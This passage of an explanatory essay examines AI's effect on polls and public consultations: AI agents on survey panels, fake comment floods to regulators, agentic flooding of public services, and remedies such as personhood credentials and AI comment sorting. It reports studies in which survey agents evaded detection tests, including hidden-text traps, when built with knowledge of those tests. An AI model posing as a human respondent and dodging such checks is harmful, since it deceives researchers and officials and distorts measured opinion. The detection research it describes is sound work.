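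The race was nearly tied, and a poll of this size has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points on each candidate's share, so a careful reader would not have treated such a small lead as meaningful. Moving the result beyond the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake responses. An attacker would also need accounts that the panel accepts and then invites to that poll. Westwood thinks panels that anyone can join are most at risk, and polls that pick people at random from phone numbers or addresses are probably immune.

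Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than remaining on a panel, where companies track each member's identity, device and behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check his results. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it. Prolific also funded a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI-generated, and about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood replies, in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and hasn't let outsiders test its detector.

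An independent study from October 2026, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues), falls between the two positions. The researchers tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught AI agents but almost never caught humans. The tests included checks of typing patterns and instructions hidden in transparent text that only software would read. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% at Prolific, which was not significantly different from the in-person group, to 41% at a service that draws on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in answers from elsewhere, so 41% is not a direct count of AI agents.

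The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were. An agent designed with full knowledge of them escaped detection every time, but it cost $6.23 to run per survey, and each survey paid only $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way. But someone who wants to influence a poll doesn't need to make money, and 52 fake responses would cost about $324 at that price, though getting the accounts would probably be harder than covering that cost.

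Real respondents also use AI, so surveys of real people can still collect answers written with the same models. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though some may not have been using a chatbot. Identity checks can't solve this problem because these respondents are real people.

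### Were opinions ever independent?

Before ChatGPT, people's opinions already had common sources. Millions read the same newspapers, parties told their supporters what to think about new issues, and campaign groups gave their members letters to sign. Schroeder and colleagues describe the age of broadcasting as a time when a few speakers addressed a mass audience. If opinions were already highly correlated, models may do little further harm. Among 1,000 people, raising the correlation from 0.10 to 0.15 reduces the effective number of independent opinions from 10 to 7, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.06 reduces it from 91 to 16. Models would therefore do the most damage among people who have been judging separately, such as peer reviewers and residents with first-hand knowledge of a street.

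Older influences on public opinion were easier to recognise than AI-generated text. Readers of a party newspaper usually know which party it supports. An official who receives 5,000 identical letters knows that one organisation wrote them and can treat them as 5,000 signatures under one argument. If a model words that argument in 5,000 different ways, the official may mistake the letters for 5,000 separate judgements. Agencies face this problem with both sincere and fake comments. However, models could in principle leave people's opinions more varied than newspapers do, because a chatbot responds to what each person tells it, while a newspaper prints the same editorial for everyone.

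Similar wording can't establish whether AI models make people's opinions less independent. A better test would give some people access to a model and not others, as Change.org's staggered launch did, and then compare their opinions and factual errors over several months. Models would be adding to the loss of independence if people with access agreed with each other more, including when they were wrong, than people who had only their usual newspapers and parties. The evidence would be especially strong if their shared mistakes matched those of a particular model and changed when its developer updated it.

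## Floods of comments to public bodies

An official who receives 5,000 differently worded letters has to work out how many people they represent and find time to read them. Both tasks were easier when a letter took an hour to write. Several public bodies have received floods of submissions in recent years. In the best-known cases, nobody has shown that AI wrote any of them, although journalists and campaigners have often blamed AI for such floods. Where officials report a lot of AI-generated text, most of it seems to come from people who sincerely want something from the government.

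### What the effort of writing revealed

Writing to an official takes time, so people mostly do it when they care about the outcome. Economists express this as a rule, which Schmitz and colleagues apply to government services: people submit a request when the benefit they expect is greater than the cost of submitting it. Few individuals calculate so neatly, but the rule often describes large groups well. If *c* is the cost of writing a letter and *v* is what being heard is worth to the sender, an official who receives a letter can infer that

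*v* > *c*.

Economists call such a message a costly signal, because its cost makes it believable. In a 2006 article cited in *DOCKET* (2026), the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson applied the idea to government agencies. He argued that when courts demand a thorough justification for each new rule, an agency will do that work only for rules it considers valuable.

Suppose 10,000 residents dislike a proposed rule, and the time each is willing to spend objecting is spread evenly between 0 and 100 minutes. The number of letters they send then depends on how long a letter takes to write.

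| Time to write a letter | Letters sent | Time the average sender would have given |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 1,000 | 95 minutes |
| 50 minutes | 5,000 | 75 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 9,500 | 52.5 minutes |
| None | 10,000 | 50 minutes |

Opinion is the same in every row. When the time needed to write a letter falls from 90 minutes to 5, the official gets more than nine times as many letters, from people who on average care a little over half as much. When a letter takes no time, it shows only that the sender would prefer the rule not to pass. An official who knew how long the letters took could correct for this. But some people spend an evening on a letter while others spend a minute with a chatbot, and if the results look alike, the official can't tell who cares a lot.

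Effort was never a fair measure of how strongly people feel, though, because a night-shift nurse with two children has less time to write than a retired lawyer. Officials used to hear from the lawyer who was mildly irritated but not from the nurse who was angry. When letters take little effort, officials can't tell from them how strongly each sender feels, but they can get a better idea of how many people hold a view. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, according to O'Brien and colleagues, whom Schmitz and colleagues cite. The additional reports were probably about problems that would have existed without the app but gone unreported.

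The inference from *v* > *c* fails completely when one person sends letters in other people's names. Writing 20,000 different letters by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, so before AI, varied wording was a reasonable sign that many people had each written their own letter. GPT-6 Luna can generate 20,000 letters of 200 words for about $3.

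### False headcounts and overloaded readers

A flood of letters can mislead officials about how many people hold a view, and it can leave them with more than they can read. Either harm can occur without the other. A parish council can easily read 50 forged letters and still be misled by them. A ministry that gets 100,000 sincere letters can count the senders accurately but may never find the one letter that points out a mistake in the ministry's calculations.

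In US federal rulemaking, a false count of commenters should do little damage, because notice and comment is not a vote and agencies look to comments mainly for facts and technical argument. One engineer who shows that an agency has underestimated the cost of a filter should count for more than a million people who say they dislike filters. Even when an agency cites a comment, it may do so only to rebut it, and it often leaves the binding text unchanged. In Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came without any change to that text.

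The number of comments on each side may still sway officials. The president appoints the heads of federal agencies and Congress controls their budgets, so agencies have political reasons to notice when 90% of commenters object. Legislatures and local boards are freer to consider popularity, and some would say it is their job. Most of the disputed cases in recent years come from bodies like these.

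An agency's duty to answer significant comments may make overload worse, since a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) cites an air quality standard on which the Environmental Protection Agency received 700,000 comments, and says that such volumes already force agencies to decide which comments to prioritise.

### Fake comments before ChatGPT

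The largest known case of fake comments, on the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) 2017 plan to repeal net neutrality, involved no language model. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and in 2021 the New York attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign against the net neutrality rules that produced about 8.5 million comments, most of them in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student had used invented names to submit about 7.7 million comments supporting the rules. The data scientist Jeff Kao traced 1.3 million of the comments against net neutrality to a single template. Software had replaced phrases with synonyms, but he could still identify the template because the same arguments came in the same order each time. The FCC repealed the rules, as it had proposed to do before the comments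 arrived, so the fake comments probably had little effect on the decision.

Two years later Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested whether a language model could avoid leaving such traces. The federal government had invited comments on Idaho's plan to impose work requirements on people in Medicaid. Weiss trained GPT-2 on past comments and used a program to submit 1,001 comments that the model generated. The website accepted them all, and they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments it received. When he showed people a mixture of human and generated comments, they identified the source correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. He then told the agency what he had done and asked it to disregard the comments.

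In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether politicians would respond to AI-written emails. They sent emails on six issues to about 7,200 US state legislators. Students wrote some of them and GPT-3 wrote the others. On three issues, the response rates were statistically indistinguishable. On the other three, legislators answered the AI emails less often, but only by about two percentage points on average. A reply is weak evidence of influence, since an assistant may send the same one to everybody, but it does show that the office treated the email as coming from a constituent.

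### The gas heaters of Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against two rules on home heating. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps and charged manufacturers a fee for each gas furnace or water heater they sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

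Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertised itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that he did not answer questions about who paid. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

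CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about 4% of them sent a message, a rate a genuine campaign could plausibly achieve. The district's staff were suspicious. As Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, they wrote to 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

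Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, because someone who discovers that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers clicking a button. Some of the denials may also be mistaken, since people forget what they have clicked.

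The staff also noticed an email thanking the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. They found that several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address, though this could also happen if the platform sends emails on behalf of real users.

AI's role is unproven. The original investigation described the comments as AI-generated but also stated that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that his company sells AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doesn't believe the denial and wants a formal investigation.

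Nobody has shown that the emails changed the result either. Klink said that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but he was describing his own campaign in a sponsored article. People inside the agency told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Their account carries more weight because they had no service to sell. Two switched votes would have reversed the decision, so even a small influence could have mattered. But board members had other reasons to vote no. According to Klink, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The US attorney for the area had threatened legal action over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the board meeting, and many of the opponents among them worried about the cost of new equipment.

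Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders knew nothing about the messages. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments opposing air-quality rules, which had been submitted through another company, Speak4. Both companies advertise AI features, but the complaints were about the use of people's names.

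### Bots that wrote nothing

In October 2023 the UK government asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and restrict vapes, including a ban on disposable ones. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. Officials judged that automated programs had submitted 90,835 of them, or 76%, and excluded those from the analysis. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that the data did not fit the path a person filling in the form would follow, and that many responses were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses.

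Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore used a freedom-of-information request to investigate the case for the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the 90,835 responses answered exactly three questions, and that more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted them, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, whereas 79.6% of the remaining responses were in favour. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls this the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference.

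The evidence doesn't support *The Guardian*'s description of the responses as the work of "AI bots". The newspaper suggested this might be the first coordinated attempt to use AI to derail health policy in the UK, but the flagged responses consisted entirely of multiple-choice answers, which a simple script can submit as easily as an advanced model. The form also had 27 boxes for written comments of up to 300 words, and the flagged responses left them all blank. The *Tobacco Control* paper refers to bots and automation but doesn't identify the technology behind them.

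Maani and Gilmore wrote that the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign and was consistent with the tobacco industry's past conduct, but that they did not have enough information to say who was responsible. They also could not check the officials' classification, because the health department refused to release the technical data. The classification is unlikely to be badly wrong, because the signs the department described are strong, but it may have excluded some sincere respondents.

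The case is still good evidence of how a false headcount could mislead. A UK consultation isn't a vote either, but the government's report encourages readers to treat it like one by giving the percentage for and against one proposal after another. Maani told *The Guardian* that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". These fakes failed because whoever sent them was careless. Someone who used a model to fill in the comment boxes, spread the responses over eight weeks and varied the answers to the other questions would have been much harder to catch.

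A similar dispute arose in Washington State in February 2026, when a state House committee considered a tax on incomes above $1 million. Anyone could register as "pro" or "con" on the legislature's website with a few clicks, without writing anything. By the day before the hearing, more than 100,000 names had been registered against the bill and fewer than 10,000 as in favour or neutral, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026). The names against it apparently included leaders of unions that were campaigning for the tax and Victoria Hunt, a state senator who was one of the bill's sponsors. Hunt said somebody had signed in on her behalf without permission.

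The committee's chair said in a statement published by Washington House Democrats (2026) that an initial investigation had found potentially tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries. Supporters of the tax counted 37,824 duplicate sign-ins against it across the House and Senate hearings, with some names entered 50 to 100 times. A sign-in consists of a name and a position, so there was no text for a model to write, and a sophisticated system would be unlikely to enter the same name 100 times. Even so, the headline of Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* (2026) called the duplicates AI comments, and *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) said the campaign appeared to be the first driven by an AI-backed system.

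Duplicates don't account for the size of the opposition either. KUOW's figures for the two hearings add up to more than 161,000 sign-ins against the tax and about 29,000 for it or neutral. Even after subtracting all 37,824 duplicates from the opposition, opposing sign-ins outnumber the rest by more than four to one. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026), a blogger's analysis of 123,289 records from the House hearing, also found signs of manipulation among the tax's supporters. Over five hours one night, 934 sign-ins in favour arrived with no repeated names, when about 60 repeats would be expected by chance. The blogger concludes that the names probably came from a prepared list. After removing names that appeared only at night on either side, he counted roughly 90,000 people against the tax and 9,100 for it.

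These totals are less reliable than they look, because the blogger treated any name that appeared in the daytime as genuine. An entry made in Hunt's name at noon would have been counted as genuine. No one can tell from the records how many of the 90,000 were real people acting for themselves, and neither side has shown who was responsible for the suspicious entries.

Even an accurate count would have been weak evidence of public opinion. KUOW explains that sign-ins mostly indicate how well interest groups can organise their members. Polls suggested that the tax could be quite popular, but the state's voters had rejected income and corporate taxes ten times in a century. Legislators still mention sign-in counts, and in 2025 a property tax bill with more than 45,000 sign-ins, almost all opposed, did not get past committee.

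A dispute about a European Union consultation on tobacco is harder to judge. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, from the French anti-smoking site Génération Sans Tabac, accuses the company of using automatically generated responses to present its own interests as citizens' views. The Critic, a British magazine, replies that 18,480 responses is not many for taxes that affect tens of millions of people, and that a 2018 consultation on daylight saving time drew 4.6 million with no conspiracy. The Critic is right that a large response doesn't prove fraud. But a modest total doesn't rule it out, because a careful operator would avoid sending a suspicious number.

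### A search for AI text at the FCC

For *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, ran Pangram's AI-text detector on all 144 comments from two FCC proceedings, one about moving telephone networks to internet technology and one about satellite licensing. The detector rated 131 comments (91%) as fully human-written, 11 as containing some AI text, and two as fully AI-generated. Measuring by passage, it rated about 3% of the text as AI-generated. The institute's post about these results discloses that Claude wrote it.

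In one of the mixed filings, from the satellite company Embratel TVSAT, the detector found almost no AI text in the opening sections, which covered the company's background and its views on foreign ownership and financial guarantees. Most of the later sections, on routine matters such as how satellite operators should report their orbits, scored above 50%. Lawyers may have written the parts that required knowledge of the company and used a model for the standard arguments. If so, the agency lost little, as long as someone at the company checked the result.

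The FCC comments came mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which employ people to write them, and neither proceeding attracted a mass campaign. The sample is useful evidence that AI text had not come to dominate ordinary technical rulemaking, but it can't show what happens when an agency gets a million comments on a controversial rule. A detector also can't identify human-written comments submitted under false names, which were the main problem in 2017.

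### Floods of sincere requests

The broadest evidence covers courts, benefits offices and complaints departments as well as consultations. Schmitz and colleagues searched for signs of agentic flooding in 12 countries and found 84 possible cases in 11 of them. They included a case only if AI could plausibly make submissions easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. In 58 cases, officials attributed the change to AI.

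In 87% of the cases, people used AI to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply, then submitted it by hand. There was little sign of software filling in government websites by itself. Most of the cases involved ordinary users acting in good faith. A few involved fraud, such as AI-generated medical certificates in Brazil, or organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

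The number of requests rose in 50 of the 84 cases, and requests became longer or more complex in 76. Both happened in 42. The two increases multiply, so if an office gets 55% more letters and each is twice as long, its staff have about three times as much to read. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and some submissions there ran to more than 4,000 pages. Shah and Levy's study of US federal courts, which Schmitz and colleagues cite, found that both the share and the average length of cases brought by people without a lawyer had risen dramatically since 2022.

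The British cases include online claims for money in the civil courts and consultations on local plans, which set out where councils will allow new building. Submissions in both became more numerous and more complex. A resident who once wrote "the road is already too busy" can now send several pages that cite planning policy. An official has to check whether those policies exist and apply, even if the resident's point is still that the road is too busy.

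None of this proves that AI caused the surges. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures on volume, and some of those figures were already rising before ChatGPT was released. Demand for public services also depends on the economy and changes in the law. Because the researchers included a case only if someone had blamed AI, their dataset can't show how often similar surges had other causes. They used Google's Gemini models to search for cases and propose entries, and one of the researchers reviewed the results.

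Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials and observers to have made the same mistake independently. This is reasonable, but these people may not have reached their judgements independently, since they all read the same news about AI, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own staffing. The dataset could also be missing many cases, because staff notice AI when a complaint arrives in polished legal prose but have no such clue when someone uses it to fill in a form with short boxes. AI has probably added to the workload of many of these services, but nobody can yet say by how much.

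Most of the surges also involve no wrongdoing. Someone who loses a disability benefit and believes the decision was wrong is entitled to challenge it, but many people used to give up because the procedure was too hard. Schmitz and colleagues point out that budgets often rely on people giving up. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for instance, bases its benefit forecasts on how many people have claimed in the past. When AI helps more eligible people to claim, the office is overloaded because more people are entitled to benefits than the government had planned for. However, claims that are easier to make are not necessarily stronger, and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had improved claimants' chances in the German courts.

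Claims management companies have long submitted standard claims in bulk, such as those for delayed flights or personal injuries, in return for a share of the payout. AI lets them do the same with more complicated claims. The claimants may be real and the claims valid, but the company decides how many to submit and profits by submitting as many as it can.

So far the damage seems moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and requests for bigger budgets, but less strain than earlier mass comment campaigns had caused, and they consider a collapse of services unlikely. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* is more alarming, predicting that public authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly. The researchers are more worried about how governments will respond, because fees and other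 barriers can be introduced quickly and deter poorer people most. Authorities in Germany and Japan have already dismissed consultation responses in batches, which saves time but may discard sincere objections.

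## How public bodies can keep consultation meaningful

Public bodies have less crude ways to cope with a flood of submissions than dismissing them in batches. They can make it harder to comment, check who is commenting, use AI to read the submissions, or ask a random selection of people rather than rely on volunteers. Each measure addresses a different problem caused by the flood.

| Response | What it restores | Whom it excludes | How it fails |
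|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, word limits and fixed forms | Some sign that senders care, and less to read | People short of money or time, and experts with long evidence | Rich campaigns pay the fee, and software fills in the form |
| Identity checks | An honest count of senders | People without the right documents or phone, or with reason to hide their name | Real people send machine-written letters |
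| Machine reading | Time to find useful comments | Nobody on paper, but summaries can lose unusual points | Officials answer comments that nobody has read |
| Surveys, citizens' panels and AI-assisted deliberation | A fairer picture of public opinion | Everyone not selected, or not online | Few people accept the invitation, and the organiser chooses the questions |

US agencies were receiving more and more comments long before ChatGPT. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted comments on proposed rules on regulations.gov. The average rose from about 46,000 a year for 2000 to 2007 to 1.52 million a year for 2016 to 2025, with a few contested rules attracting very large numbers. Any remedy therefore has to work for ordinary mass campaigns as well as for AI-generated comments.

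### Making it harder to comment

Charging a fee is a crude way to deter mass submissions. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-drafted ones, according to RadicalxChange. At $5 per comment, sending 20,000 fake letters would cost $100,000. That would stop a prankster, but a company with far more at stake could treat it as an ordinary campaign expense. Payment records might at least help investigators trace the money. A $5 fee also matters much more to someone living on benefits than to a retired lawyer, so willingness to pay would depend on wealth as much as concern.

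Word limits shorten each comment but don't reduce the number of comments. Even with a 300-word limit, 40,000 comments could add up to 12 million words, which would take one person about 20 weeks to read full-time. A strict limit also cuts the detailed evidence that officials most need. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) found that 57% of 786,197 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 2010 to 2022 consisted only of an attached file, which is how organisations often send their evidence. A reasonable compromise is to ask everyone for a short summary and let them attach whatever they like.

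Tick-box forms make responses easy to count but also easy to fake, as the simple scripts in the UK vaping consultation showed. Officials can't learn anything from these forms that the designer hadn't thought of. Now that AI can help fill in long forms, the tedium falls mainly on people who don't use it.

### Checking who is commenting

Some false headcounts are simple to fix. Until September 2026, regulations.gov asked people who attached a file to a comment how many people or organisations it represented, and added their answer to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, whose total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters relying on the same counter had written that a proposal on federal grants drew 500,000 comments, when the true figure was about 165,000. The agency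 that runs the site removed the question on 4 September, without excluding anyone from commenting.

Sending a confirmation link to each commenter's email address would also be cheap. It could catch campaigns that use real people's names and email addresses without permission, but not campaigns that set up their own email accounts.

Congress is considering a broader requirement, H.R. 9643, the Comment Integrity and Management Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, meaning large organised submissions of identical or "substantively identical" comments, and adopt a policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments. The bill describes mass comments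 as a vital part of the process and does not change how agencies must consider them.

The sponsor, Clay Higgins, says in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that the problem predates AI and that many of the identical comments he noticed came from false profiles. The committee approved the bill 24 to 19 on 22 July 2026. According to Legis1, the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour. In August, LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) still listed that vote as the latest step. LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) records that an earlier version passed the House in 2024 and went to a Senate committee, but it never became law. The current bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

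The bill's check would do little about AI-generated text because it tests whether a human submits a comment, not whether a human wrote it. In most known cases of agentic flooding, people submitted the AI-generated text by hand, so they would have passed the check. The bill also doesn't require agencies to check that commenters are who they say they are or that they comment only once, so one person could pass the check 100 times and submit 100 comments under other people's names.

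Personhood credentials would close that second gap. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed them as a way for people to show online services that they are real without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a design study, describes three parties: the user, an issuer and the service that wants proof. In a public consultation, the system could work like this:

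1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, and puts one on their phone.
2. When the person comments, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the public body that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
3. The phone also computes a code from the credential and the name of the consultation. If the same person comments twice, the codes match. In another consultation the code is different, so nobody can use the codes to link that person's comments.

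*BioBind* (2026) points out that uniqueness and unlinkability are separate properties. A national identity number can ensure that each person comments only once, but it also links everything they submit. World ID, already in use, checks uniqueness by scanning people's irises with a device called the Orb. This helps people who have no passport, but they have to trust the company with an eye scan. World ID's designers have also drafted a way to recheck users by matching their faces on a secure cloud server that would have access to the raw images, so the privacy of such a system depends on where each check takes place.

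A verified person can still submit an AI-generated letter, because the credential doesn't show how the letter was written. For $10,000, a company could pay 5,000 verified people $2 each to submit AI-generated letters. In the Southern California heating dispute, credentials could have shown whether 20,000 different people sent the emails, but not how many of them cared about gas heaters before the campaign contacted them.

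Identity checks also threaten anonymous comment, which regulations.gov allows. A factory worker who knows that their employer breaks the current rules may speak up only if nobody can identify them. An immigrant without legal status might never comment on an immigration rule under their own name. Anonymity makes factual claims harder to trust, because officials can't ask follow-up questions, but it doesn't weaken an argument that officials can check for themselves. Public bodies can keep most of the benefits of both identity checks and anonymity by accepting evidence from anyone and requiring proof of personhood only from people who want to be included in a count.

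### Using AI to read comments

*Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) handles public comments. Most tax rules draw few comments, and half of the ten proposals that GAO picked at random had received 11 or fewer. But a 2023 proposal on digital assets such as cryptocurrencies drew 44,821 comments, and one on clean hydrogen drew 29,989. Some commenters on digital assets said they had used AI, and others complained that AI "spam" would drown out their concerns.

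IRS officials told GAO that AI words each person's comment differently even when the point is the same. They also believe they must address every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it. An agency can answer 5,000 comments that make the same argument with a single reply, but someone has to identify those comments first.

The IRS has software that finds near-identical comments but has used it for only about five proposals. Officials sometimes find it slower than sorting by hand because they have to upload the comments first. The agency has no AI tool for analysing comments, no way to recognise AI-generated ones and no policy on either AI or mass campaigns. GAO recommended that it adopt such a policy. The Treasury disagreed, saying that its guidelines reflect long experience and are deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments. Officials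 said they had enough staff for both floods of comments and that neither substantially delayed the rules, though this is less reassuring about a flood ten times as large.

At least seven agencies use AI to help analyse comments, according to *DOCKET*. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposal. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment.

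Sorting comments by support and opposition is of limited use, since the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many people are on each side. Grouping them by argument would save more time. A typical program converts each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups those whose numbers are close. This can catch the same argument made in different words, which software that looks for shared phrases misses. A language model then describes each group, and officials read a few examples.

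The themes an agency finds in public comments depend on which model it uses to sort them. *When Models Disagree* (2026) used several models to analyse 1,260 comments on what food shops must stock to accept food stamps. Models that were about equally good at recognising support and opposition sorted the comments into substantially different themes. An agency that tests a model only on support and opposition would miss this. Running two models and having a person read the comments they sort differently would be a sensible precaution.

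Models may also treat commenters unequally. They use long inputs unevenly and can neglect the middle. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) raises this problem for debates, where the order of speakers could affect who appears in a summary. Officials can test for this by shuffling the comments and summarising them again. Bias towards certain interests is harder to detect. When asked how proposed rules should change, most models in *DOCKET* agreed most often with government and industry commenters and least often with labour unions. This is a good reason to check whether the same models summarise unions' comments fairly, though it doesn't prove that they don't.

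Even an accurate tool can get an agency into legal trouble. Suppose 200 comments in a large consultation raise points that need an answer, and the tool finds 97% of them. The agency would miss six, and a court could strike down the rule over a single one. Agencies must also give reasons for their decisions, and Lee quotes an AI researcher's view that people generally can't understand how current systems reach their conclusions. This matters a great deal if the tool decides which comments are significant, but little if it only groups comments and an official reads the originals.

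Having AI write the replies is riskier still. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, argues that the duty to answer comments improves rules because people who have to write a reply sometimes discover that they were wrong. If a model drafts the reply, officials may not discover their mistake, even if one of them approves the text afterwards. An agency could also instruct a model to rebut every critical comment, whereas an employee given the same order might develop doubts. Aida accepts that officials can be closed-minded too and may have settled on a rule before anybody comments. She recommends that agencies disclose when they use AI, and perhaps which models and instructions they used, so that courts can at least see how an agency produced its answers.

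### Asking a random selection of people

Suppose a region has 2 million adults, of whom 40% oppose a rule on home heating and 60% support it. Opponents are more motivated to write, so 19,000 of them email the agency, compared with 1,000 supporters. Of the 20,000 emails, 95% are against the rule.

Even if every email is genuine, the agency can be sure only that at least 19,000 adults oppose the rule and at least 1,000 support it. The share of adults who oppose it could be anywhere from about 1% to 99.95%. Another 20,000 emails would hardly narrow that range.

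A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen adults would be far more informative. If *p* is the share who oppose the rule and *n* the number of people surveyed, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*),

which is 3 percentage points here. The survey would usually put opposition between 37% and 43%, and the margin would be almost the same for a region ten times as large.

Real surveys are less accurate than this because many people don't answer. If opponents were one and a half times as likely to answer as supporters, the survey would show 50% opposition. That error is serious, but it is smaller than the skew in the emails, which opponents were about 28 times as likely as supporters to send. Recruiting people at random from a list of addresses should also keep out most AI respondents.

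A survey about heat pumps mostly collects first reactions, including from people who have never thought about them. Citizens' panels give a randomly selected group time to hear evidence and discuss it. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households and chose 110 people from about 1,750 volunteers. They matched the group to the population by age, education and other characteristics. These included concern about climate change, because people who care about a subject are more likely to volunteer. A panel of this size is too small to measure opinion precisely, and its margin of error would be about 9 percentage points even if nobody had refused to take part. It can show what ordinary people conclude after studying a question, but whoever pays for it chooses the question and usually has a say in which experts speak.

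AI could let many more people deliberate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. In groups of about five, people in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted many group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated vote based on these predictions selected the most widely acceptable ones. Members then ranked the selected statements and criticised the top-ranked one, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

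The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, but groups whose members only exchanged opinions did not converge. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who resembled the UK population.

A preference of 56% is a modest win, especially as the human mediators were participants and not professionals. Group members never spoke to one another, so they had less chance to build trust or change each other's minds directly. The system doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. If many groups use the same model as a mediator, their conclusions may also be less independent than they look. However, the revised statements took account of criticism from minorities, which suggests that the system wasn't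 just recording the majority's view.

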